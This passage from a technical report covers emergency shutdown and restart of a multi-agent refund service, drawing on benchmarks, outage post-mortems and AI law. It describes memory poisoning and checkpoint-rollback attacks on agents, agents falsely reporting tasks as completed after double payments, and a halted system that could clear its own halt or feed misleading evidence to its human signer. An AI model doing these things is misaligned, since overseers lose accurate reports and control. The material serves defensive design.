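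The retailer can resolve this in two ways. If the provider guarantees that every request takes effect within *Δ* seconds or not at all, the retailer can wait *Δ* + *λ* seconds after the original request and then trust the records. If *Δ* is 90 and *λ* is 120, the wait is three and a half minutes. However, few providers publish such a limit. Alternatively, the retailer can resend the request with the same idempotency key. The provider then makes the payment when the first copy arrives and ignores the other.

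Li tested nine recent models on simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When a payment or other write had gone through but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and produced duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Even the agents that waited at least a minute before resending caused a duplicate in all 123 runs. Offering idempotency keys for every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In the 432 cases where the request was still in transit and the agent reused its original key, there were no duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a retailer can't rely on its agents to report double refunds.

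Idempotency keys have limits that matter more after a shutdown than in ordinary use:

- **The provider has to honour them.** Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, attached keys to every change that two small models made in 12 workflows. The three services that supported keys had no duplicates. Five services with no protection of any kind had duplicates in all 400 trials.
- **They expire.** In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for tools that agents use, the service recognises a repeat for 24 hours by default. If the refund service stays down for 30 hours, resending the third payment could pay it twice.
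- **They have to stay the same.** The retailer therefore has to save the original key with each request, where a restarted worker can find it.

After a breach or data corruption, the retailer may no longer want to pay the third refund, in which case resending it would be wrong. The retailer then has to ask the provider to cancel the request or confirm that it can no longer take effect. Revoking the payment key may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues distinguish providers that check permission only when they accept a request from those that check again when it takes effect. With the first kind, a payment accepted before the revocation can still go out afterwards.

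Deciding when to look up, wait, resend or call a person doesn't seem to need elaborate planning. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner that looked several steps ahead with three simpler policies on 37 simulated cases, and each of the four safely completed 28. The planner's recommendations did help two language models, which completed 30 of 58 cases with them and 9 with the evidence alone. However, the planner knew in advance every way the provider might behave, which a real retailer would not. For 3 payments, a short written procedure is probably enough.

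A retailer that prevents a second payment must still repair its own records. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) repeatedly crashed a program that ran agents' actions, including after an action had taken effect but before the program recorded it. When the program kept a lasting record of actions but did not check it against the outside service, it duplicated no actions, yet it could not determine what had happened after any of 100 such crashes. The full design, which included that check, recovered in all 300 of its recovery tests.

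### SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

SagaLLM was an early attempt to apply sagas to teams of agents. A language model drafts a plan, the user approves it, and the system carries out each step with a compensation ready. The system stores completed actions and the dependencies between them outside the model. Separate checking agents, each given only a small amount of text, look for broken constraints.

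Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four problems about coordinating travel to a dinner or a wedding. In one, an accident near the airport tripled travel times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set off for the airport at 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. GPT-4o made similar errors, Claude 3.7 failed to apply the delay, and OpenAI's o1 found a workable but crude plan. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the delay correctly. A planner that forgets completed actions would be dangerous in a repair, because it could pay the same refund twice. But the tests are worked examples without success rates, and they only required compensating by revising a schedule, which is much easier than recovering money.

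*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the recovery from the model into separate software. The software records every tool call before it runs and updates the entry when the call completes or fails. After a temporary error, it retries the call, pausing between attempts. If that doesn't work, it prompts a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it uses the log to undo all the completed actions, latest first, and reports to the agent what it has undone. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". Otherwise, RAC uses a model to work this out.

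The table compares RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent built on LangGraph, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three tests involved failures not mentioned in the instructions.

| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail customer service | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom customer service | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
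| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The customer-service scores count a safe refusal as a success, but in the telecom test SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC also took much less time and used far fewer tokens on the harder planning problems. Both systems solved the wedding problem every time, but SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent breakdown, it replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a refund service, an unnecessary compensation could mean reclaiming money from a customer who was entitled to it.

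The flight-booking test most closely resembles repairing a partial shutdown, because the system has to cancel two completed bookings after the third fails. RAC did worst on this test. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC and every other system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure reliability, and the comparison with SagaLLM is uncertain because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code.

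Two of RAC's design choices would be risky for the refund service. It retries after a temporary error, which risks a double payment unless the tool attaches an idempotency key. And if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues argue that stopping for every such tool would block harmless actions like printing. But the email agent's messages would then remain uncorrected, and RAC's report would not flag them.

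### Exact recovery or an acceptable state

Researchers disagree about what a repair should achieve. According to Perera and colleagues, a 2005 paper by Unruh and colleagues argued that many agent systems can't achieve strictly consistent recovery and should instead use retries and compensation to reach an acceptable state. SagaLLM and RAC both build on that paper but set stricter goals. In SagaLLM, Chang and Geng want each workflow either to finish completely or to return coherently to where it began. In RAC, Perera and colleagues want no unintended side effects to remain, whatever the outcome.

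The argument for a strict goal is that a state can look acceptable but hide harm. If a customer receives two refunds and the retailer reclaims one, the total is right, but reclaiming the money may have left the customer overdrawn. Li counts such a payment as a duplicate even after it is reversed, and Zhu and colleagues check the whole history of effects as well as the final state.

A retailer can't make an outside service undo what it has already done. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, reviews earlier systems and finds that each one's guarantees for outside effects depend on specific mechanisms with a limited scope. It makes no general claim that an action will happen exactly once. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise accept that no layer above the tools can ensure that different outside services either all release their effects together or release none.

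Both goals have a place in the refund service. The retailer controls its order database and credit ledger, so it can reasonably require them to match exactly. For payments and emails, it should define an acceptable state before any emergency, for example that every customer ends up with the right amount and everyone who received a false message gets a correction. In both cases, the retailer should keep an exact record of what happened, even if the repair is inexact.

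### Knight Capital's partial reversal

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of software that sent customers' orders to the stock market. This account comes from the US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). The software split each large order into smaller ones and ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

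The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server that morning, Power Peg sent small orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

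In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. The company lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated the Power Peg code that remained on those servers. The staff needed to reverse the flag's new meaning along with the code. A retailer could make the same mistake by returning the refund worker to an earlier version while the planner keeps sending jobs in a new format.

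Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff also had time to act before trading opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

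### Stopping everything or isolating one part

Disconnecting only the eighth server would have stopped the faulty orders and left the other seven working, but Knight's staff didn't know it was the source. At a loss of $10 million a minute, five minutes spent on a wrong guess cost about $50 million. The staff could have disconnected the whole program without diagnosing the fault. That would have stopped a program that handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, but customers' orders could have waited or gone through another broker.

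Isolating one component is a deliberate partial shutdown, so it can create any of the states described earlier. It works best when the evidence points clearly to one component, the retailer can cut every link to it, and the other components have not yet used its output. An email agent that sends garbled messages meets these conditions, but a fraud model that gives wrong scores doesn't, because the planner has already used those scores to approve jobs that are now in the queue.

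Stopping every component prevents an unknown fault from spreading and lets engineers compare records that are no longer changing. But it interrupts more work than a partial shutdown, and each component that stops midway may leave another transaction half-finished. Each additional component that has to stop also raises the chance that at least one keeps running.

When payments are already fenced, engineers can start by isolating the component they suspect, because a wrong guess about the source would only waste time and perhaps create some bad records.

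### What to preserve before repair begins

Repair destroys evidence, because reconciling two copies of a record overwrites one of them and reinstalling a server removes the code that caused the fault. There is little legal guidance on what to keep. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of what an operator must preserve after a stop. The table is a suggested list of what to keep for the refund service, starting with what disappears soonest.

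| Record | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running agents and programs | What each one was doing, and whether an attacker had altered it | It disappears when the program stops |
| Payment requests, their idempotency keys and the provider's replies | Whether sending a payment again would pay it twice | The provider's record of the keys expires |
| Jobs in the queue and unsent emails | Which refunds were genuine | A restarted worker processes them |
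| Every copy of a disputed record | Which change came from the fault | Engineers overwrite one copy with another |
| Code and settings on each server | Whether all the servers were running the same version | Engineers reinstall the software |
| The shutdown engine's log, with all revoked permissions | Which actions came after the stop | Someone restores an older backup over it |
| Access logs and warning messages | When the failure began | Routine deletion removes them |

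Engineers should copy these records to storage that no part of the refund service can write to, store a checksum with each copy, and repair a second copy. Xu's program adds protection by linking each record to the one before it with a cryptographic code, so that altering an old record breaks the chain. Someone who holds the secret key and controls every copy could still forge a new chain.

Strict record-keeping also has drawbacks. Xu's full design handled only about one-seventh as many actions as the simplest version. It also didn't mark an action as complete without evidence, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when he made evidence writes fail. That delay may be acceptable for refunds, but not for an emergency stop. In a breach, fencing payments and revoking the key still come first. Neither step erases the worker's memory, so engineers can save it before they stop the worker.

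## Restarting the system and rehearsing the procedure

Once engineers have repaired the records, the retailer will want to restart its refund service. A restart can undo the benefit of the shutdown within minutes if the original fault is still in the system. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its tests without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

### Conditions for a restart

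After a breach, engineers have to rebuild every machine the attacker could have controlled, using software from a source the attacker could not alter. Searching the old machines for traces of the attack is less reliable, because an attacker with administrator access can tamper with the search tools. Engineers should issue new credentials after the rebuild. If the retailer put a new payment key on a machine the attacker still controlled, the attacker could copy it as easily as the old one. Salesloft's customers ran a similar risk when they reconnected Drift in August 2025.

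After an infrastructure failure, the service needs power, a network and spare capacity to clear the backlog. Suppose customers request 8 refunds a minute, the service can pay 10, and the outage lasts two hours. The backlog is then 960 refunds, and clearing it at the spare 2 a minute takes eight hours. Raising capacity to 20 a minute would cut that to 80 minutes. Power and the network also have to stay up for some time before the restart, because a second failure partway through would create a new set of half-finished transactions.

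After data corruption, the retailer needs a verified copy of the records. To verify a copy, engineers can restore it on an isolated machine, check that no order has more refunds than payments, and compare its refunds with the payment provider's list. They also have to find whatever wrote the false records, or it will corrupt the clean copy too. If they still don't know which failure occurred, it is safest to meet the conditions for all three failures.

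### How memories and checkpoints bring the fault back

Restoring a clean database isn't enough if the agents' long-term memory still contains the false orders. Many agents save notes from earlier sessions in this memory and search them during later ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker's document that describes a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a supplier's money to an obsolete account.

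The researchers planted 310 such instructions in each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The instructions persisted in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked each agent to clean up its memory, without naming the bad entry. The agents removed the bad entry in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, kept all the good memories they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The rate at which they did both ranged from 21% to 93% between combinations, and the same memory system, A-MEM, was part of both the worst and the best combinations. A retailer would therefore have to test its own combination.

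*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indexes and copies as places from which deleted content can return after an apparent cleanup. Rebuilding the planner's search index from the repaired records is therefore safer than deleting single entries from the old one.

The agent may also have drawn conclusions from the bad memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three poisoned memories led an agent to name the wrong button on a web page. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still answered wrongly. Wiping the whole memory also failed, because the agent lost information it needed. It answered correctly only after the repair replayed the steps that had depended on the bad memories. For the refund service, this means deciding the affected cases again after cleaning the planner's memory.

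Bad entries are easier to find if each memory has a record of its source and time. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a format for agents' memory operations, found in tests that such records were the most effective means of recovery. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping everything both score 0. The scanner was designed to detect hidden commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts. With records of source and time, the retailer could remove everything the planner had learned from the corrupted database since Monday morning.

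Restarting from a saved checkpoint can cause problems because the checkpoint may cover only part of the system. *Safe to Resume?* describes an attack in which an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. A rollback then restores the project's files from before the cleanup but leaves the scan result in place, so the agent releases the malicious code as verified. Of 1,735 runs on five systems, 67.2% had a mismatch between restored and unrestored internal state that could affect the task. Snapshots of the whole virtual machine avoided this mismatch.

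Restoring an agent from a checkpoint also defeats idempotency keys if the agent generates the keys itself. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then crashed the agent and restored it to a point before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent generated a new reference number and the bank paid twice. In 10 trials without a restore, there were no duplicate payments. They also had agents use a single-use approval, then restored them to a point before they had used it. An approval service that checked only the signature accepted the approval again both times, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

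The retailer can avoid most of this by restarting the planner from the repaired records instead of a checkpoint. It would reopen each unfinished case, attach the original payment key from the records, and ask for any approval again.

### Why restart is not shutdown in reverse

Reversing the shutdown sequence gives a reasonable first draft of the restart plan. The order database stopped last, so it starts first, and the intake agent starts last because new cases would only lengthen the backlog. But some pairs of components need each other to start. This dependency causes little trouble while both are running, so it can go unnoticed until both are down.

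*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Meta. Meta's scheduler starts and stops the programs in a data centre. A faulty update made it stop programs that should have kept running, including the one that stored the scheduler's own data. The scheduler then failed. Engineers normally reverse an update through the scheduler, so they couldn't reverse this one.

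Meta recovered with a tool that starts programs without the scheduler. It used the tool to run a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off, and this copy restarted everything else. Meta then reversed the update in the usual way. Only one data centre was affected, and Meta had moved its users' traffic elsewhere. Afterwards, Meta put the storage program under a separate, higher-level scheduler. It also tests new code for circular start-up dependencies before release, and keeps a recovery kit for any that the tests miss (Meta, 2026).

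The refund service has a similar circular dependency between the fraud model and the worker. The retailer can break it by starting the fraud model from a version saved before the failure, with updates off. A circular dependency would be worse if the shutdown engine kept its log in the order database, because the database would need a lease from the engine to start, and the engine would need the database to issue one.

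Queued work is another reason to change the order. By the restart, some of the 40 jobs may be for customers whom staff have already refunded by hand, or may be based on false orders. The gate will also reject the jobs because they carry the old epoch number. The planner has to start before the worker and decide those cases again, but a strict reversal would start the worker first.

A component that is running may still not be ready. When Meta (2023) restores a whole region of data centres after a planned shutdown, it starts the control programs first and then the data services. It then fills the caches, which hold recent answers to avoid repeated database lookups, and waits for lagging copies of the data to catch up before letting users' traffic return.

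### Recovery tools that need the failed network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer ran a maintenance command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, but it disconnected the data centres worldwide. A checking program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented this.

An automatic safety response made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. A site that can't reach the data centres stops advertising itself to the internet, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. This is sensible when one site fails, because the others take over. When the backbone failed, every site did this at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers were still working. Components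 that stop themselves when they lose contact with a shutdown engine could likewise all stop at once.

The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate one meant for emergencies. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages also relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The company still considers that security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

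The retailer should check that its engineers can restart the refund service when its network, login system and DNS are all down. They would need credentials for logging in locally, as well as a copy of the procedure and a list of IP addresses, both stored outside the system. The credentials would also be useful to a thief, so the retailer could keep them in a safe and replace them after each use.

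Facebook still faced risks after restoring its backbone network. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and restoring that load suddenly could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. A surge of users could also have crashed the services again. Facebook used its experience from earlier drills to bring services back gradually, and it had no further system-wide failures.

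### Everything reconnecting at once

A surge of requests can keep a system down after the original fault has gone. Suppose 10,000 components request new leases from a shutdown engine at the same moment. The engine can grant 100 leases a second, and each component retries if it gets no answer within 30 seconds. The first 3,000 components get leases. The other 7,000 retry, but their expired requests are still in the queue, and the engine spends the next 70 seconds answering them. By then, the second requests have expired too. Unless the engine discards expired requests, no more components get leases. If each component waited a random time of up to 200 seconds before its first request, about 50 requests would arrive each second and the engine could answer them promptly.

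Engineers call this a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. In its simulation of repeated requests, the server's queue was still full ten minutes after the load returned to normal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, which found that repeated requests helped sustain more than half of them.

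Amazon's outage of October 2025 followed this pattern, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Three independent programs update the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One program checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then stalled. Another program applied a newer plan, which the first then overwrote with its outdated one. A cleanup process deleted the outdated plan, leaving DynamoDB with no address. A fence that compared plan numbers at each write would probably have blocked the outdated plan.

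The fault lasted from 11:48 p.m. until 2:25 a.m. During that time, leases expired on the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, because renewing the leases required DynamoDB. Virtual machines already running kept working, but Amazon couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that requests timed out before it could finish them, and each one went back into the queue.

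| Time on 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's addresses are back, and mass lease renewal begins |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and restart selected management machines, which clears their queues |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every server has a lease, but a backlog of network settings delays new virtual machines |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic response that was removing healthy capacity |
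| 10:36 a.m. | The network backlog has cleared |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers have removed the last limits on EC2 requests |

Amazon fixed the original fault in just over two and a half hours, but EC2 took more than eleven hours longer to recover. Engineers had no established procedure for the collapse in lease renewals and tried several remedies before one worked. The system also removed healthy capacity at 9:36 because health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The machines alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing them and putting them back.

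Retries can also keep an AI model server from recovering after an overload. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent requests to a model server at 60% of its capacity and then overloaded it for 107 seconds. Each client gave up on a request after 120 seconds and tried up to three more times. If every request is attempted four times, a load of 60% becomes 240%, and the server answered none of the requests sent in the following 12 minutes. Without retries, service to one of the tested models recovered in eight or nine minutes.

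When the server cancelled abandoned requests, only 12% to 38% of later requests received an answer, because each retry joined the back of the queue and timed out just as the server reached it. Limiting retries to 10% of new requests restored service but left many requests from the overload unanswered. Connecting each retry to the work already running for the same request was the most complete remedy. The server then answered every request from the overload onwards, though some late. This remedy failed when the server cancelled abandoned work at once, but worked again when the server waited ten seconds first. After a full shutdown, no work is running for a retry to join, so when the retailer restarts the agents, it has to limit their requests to the model.

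### Restarting the refund service in stages

In this plan, the gate blocks every payment until the records match. Each stage begins only after the retailer has met the condition for the previous stage.

| Stage | What starts | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown engine and gate | The gate refuses a test request that carries the old epoch number |
| 2 | Order database, for reading only | Its refunds match the provider's list, including the 3 payments that were unanswered |
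| 3 | Fraud model, from a saved version with updates off | Its scores on a fixed set of old cases match the earlier scores |
| 4 | Planner and queue, with writing to the database on | Staff agree with a sample of its new decisions on the 40 jobs |
| 5 | Refund worker, with payments still off | The requests it sends to the gate match the decisions, once per refund and with the original keys |
| 6 | Payments, at 1 a minute | The provider's list matches the database for an hour |
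| 7 | Email agent, then intake, then fraud model updates, with payments rising to 10 a minute | The backlog shrinks and the records still match |

The fifth stage is a rehearsal with real cases. The worker behaves normally, and staff can find a duplicate in the gate's log before any money leaves. In the sixth stage, an error that takes ten minutes to notice affects 10 refunds instead of 100. The email agent waits for payments to start, because otherwise it might announce refunds that the gate is refusing. If a condition fails, the retailer goes back one stage, and raises the epoch number again if any payment has gone out in error.

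### Who may clear a halt

Someone other than the halted system should decide whether these conditions are met. In Fernandez's design, a monitor halts an agent when its behaviour drifts too far from a recorded baseline. If the system could change its own baseline, it could clear any halt by recording its new behaviour as normal. Fernandez therefore leaves any halt that does not soon clear by itself to a named person, who signs a decision to resume, refuse or set a new baseline.

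The signed record has two parts. The system supplies the evidence, including the size of the drift, the cause of the halt, the time, and digital fingerprints of the baseline and the activity log. The person adds the decision, its scope and the reason for it. The signature covers both parts, so nobody can change either part unnoticed or attach an old approval to a new halt.

Fernandez simulated 3,812 halts. Automatic recovery cleared 2,012, and the other 1,800 ended with a signed record, so none remained unresolved. The checking program rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a record. In a further test, numbering each halt helped prevent the reuse of an approval. The program accepted the same approval 1,000 times when it checked only that the record was less than five minutes old, but only once when it also kept a list of the halts it had already settled.

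The tests show that the record is hard to fake, but they reveal little about whether people would decide well, because they used a stand-in for the AI model and an automatic rule in place of the person. With its standard settings, that rule approved a restart in all 1,800 cases. Anyone who steals a signer's key can also approve a restart. Requiring two signers makes this harder, and the program rejected all 2,000 attempts to meet that requirement with only one genuine key.

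The evidence is a weaker point because the halted system prepares it. A compromised system could report a small drift and a harmless cause, and an honest person might sign. The retailer should also give the signer evidence from outside the system, such as the payment provider's list and the verifier's report that the old authority has ended.

### How often to test

A shutdown system spends most of its life waiting, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency. Safety engineers estimate the average probability that such a system fails when needed as

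PFD ≈ *λT* / 2,

where PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand", *λ* is the rate of failures that nothing but a test would detect, and *T* is the time between tests. The chance that the system has already failed grows from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next one, and the average is half of that. The approximation holds when *λT* is small and each test finds and repairs every fault.

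With 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years, yearly tests give 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, so the system would fail in one emergency out of 20. Monthly tests give 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.004, which is one in 240. Frequent testing matters more when several parts have to work. If each of the refund service's seven components had its own stop mechanism with this failure rate, and the failures were independent, at least one would fail in about 30% of emergencies with yearly tests and 3% with monthly ones.

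Frequent tests help much less if they always omit the same part. Suppose monthly tests detect only four-fifths of the faults, and the rest stay hidden for five years. These hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, so they alone add 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.05 to the average probability that the shutdown fails when needed. That equals the total probability if the retailer ran only one complete test a year. Before its October 2021 outage, Facebook had rehearsed losing services, data centres and whole regions, but never its backbone.

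The formula also assumes that faults appear at a steady rate. That assumption fits a corroding valve better than it fits software, which usually breaks when someone changes it. For example, a new tool that bypasses the gate creates a fault the day it is released. The retailer should therefore test the shutdown after every change to the components, credentials or network, as well as once a month.

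### Rehearsing a shutdown and a restart

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds, for example by killing a program or cutting a connection. AWS recommends doing this on a schedule for multi-agent systems. It warns that teams often prepare a fallback but don't use it until a real incident, when they discover its gaps. After the October 2025 outage, AWS announced new tests of the lease recovery process alongside its existing scale tests.

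Facebook began large drills after Hurricane Sandy threatened two of its data centres in 2012. Data Center Knowledge (2016) reports that the drills usually involved the entire engineering team and much of the rest of the company. Maelstrom's regular drills tested restoring traffic as well as draining it.

Later drills shut down and restarted every server in a region. In the first one, the program that sent the stop signal also responded to it and shut down too early, leaving orphaned services that nothing could stop. Meta now exempts its control programs from power-related shutdown signals. A retailer's shutdown engine needs the same exemption if it runs on the platform it controls.

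Meta has since cut the power to large production regions without preparing them. It worked up to this by practising on regions not yet in use, copies of production regions, and its newest and smallest live regions. It also decided beforehand which harms a drill must never cause, such as lost data or permanent damage to a building, and which it would tolerate, such as brief errors. Engineers have to practise too, because they rarely use recovery tools in ordinary work. Lopreiato and colleagues made regular drills mandatory for their team.

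The retailer could first run the drill on a copy of the refund service that pays a simulated provider, then on the live service at a quiet hour, using small refunds to its own account. In some drills, it should cut the engine's connection to the worker, so that stopping the worker depends on the lease. In others, it should not tell staff the cause, so that they have to choose the first step as they would in an emergency.

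| What to measure | How to measure it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last payment the provider accepts | Ending at the last acknowledgement, when a thread may still be running |
| Components missed | Compare the components that stopped with the running programs, network traffic and active keys | Relying on the engine's inventory, which may omit the same component |
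| Effects after the stop | Send test refunds with the old epoch number by every known route, then look for them in the provider's records | Counting only the requests that reached the gate |
| Time to restore | From the decision to restart until the backlog has gone and all limits are off | Ending at the first successful refund |

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the procedure works. If 12 monthly drills all end without a late payment, the chance of one could still be as high as 22% per drill, at 95% confidence. Full drills are too disruptive to hold every day, but a program could send one outdated test request to the gate each morning. A year without a failure would lower the upper limit to about 0.8% per test for the gate, but not for the rest of the shutdown.

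## Who may order a shutdown and what the law requires

The retailer can rehearse stopping its own planner, queue and worker, but parts of the refund service run on other firms' equipment. The developer of the planner's model can stop the model from answering. The cloud company can shut down the servers that run the retailer's programs, and the payment provider can block the payment key. The retailer, as the deployer, can halt its programs and withdraw its permissions. None of these firms can stop the whole service alone. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a stopping point the "intervention owner". This party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

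This division causes trouble mainly when one firm doubts the alarm, would lose money by stopping, or can't tell whether the caller has any right to demand a stop. Perez divides the problem into four questions, only the first of which is an engineering question: which parts someone can stop, who may stop them, what evidence justifies stopping them, and whose knowledge counts.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

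Perez examined these questions using real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez wrote the classification rules in advance, settled disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

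| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the system | 972 |
| A company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents, about 80%. In 340 of these, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but none was in place. Perez judged that 506 of those lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

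The 80% figure should be read with caution because, under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. One of his "no stop" cases is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer, though no court or agency could have interrupted it. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it will miss many successful stops that drew no attention.

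The finding about legal authority is weaker than it appears because, as Perez acknowledges, it depends heavily on one of his classification rules. The rule automatically classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

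The pattern reverses for agentic systems. In 35 incidents involving them, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of these the technical capacity to stop was missing. Legal authority to halt an agent is of little use without the technical means to do it. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study contains very little evidence about systems like the refund service.

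### What existing laws require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only three of those requirements apply to a system in operation: those in the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

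None of the forty sets an order for shutdown steps or provides for a halt at several places at once. None covers the servers, processors or power supply an agent depends on. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or withholding a model, but don't commit the companies to being able to halt a model already running.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so a provider could call the result of either an immediate stop or a controlled stop safe, even though the two would leave the refund worker in different conditions.

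No public authority may shut down an AI system directly. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend its use of a system when it has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk, but the deployer can't inspect the model, and the provider writes the instructions. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system, but the company can have up to 15 working days to comply, a deadline better suited to a defective product than to an agent that is sending payments.

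The duties can also move away from the firm that controls the system. A retailer that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. The original developer must still give the retailer information and technical access, but the Act requires this help for proving compliance and doesn't mention stopping the system.

These high-risk duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the stop-button requirement and the deployer's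 duty to suspend.

For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly so that technical standards can be ready first. Those standards could supply the missing definition of a safe state. Even then, the refund service would probably fall outside Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

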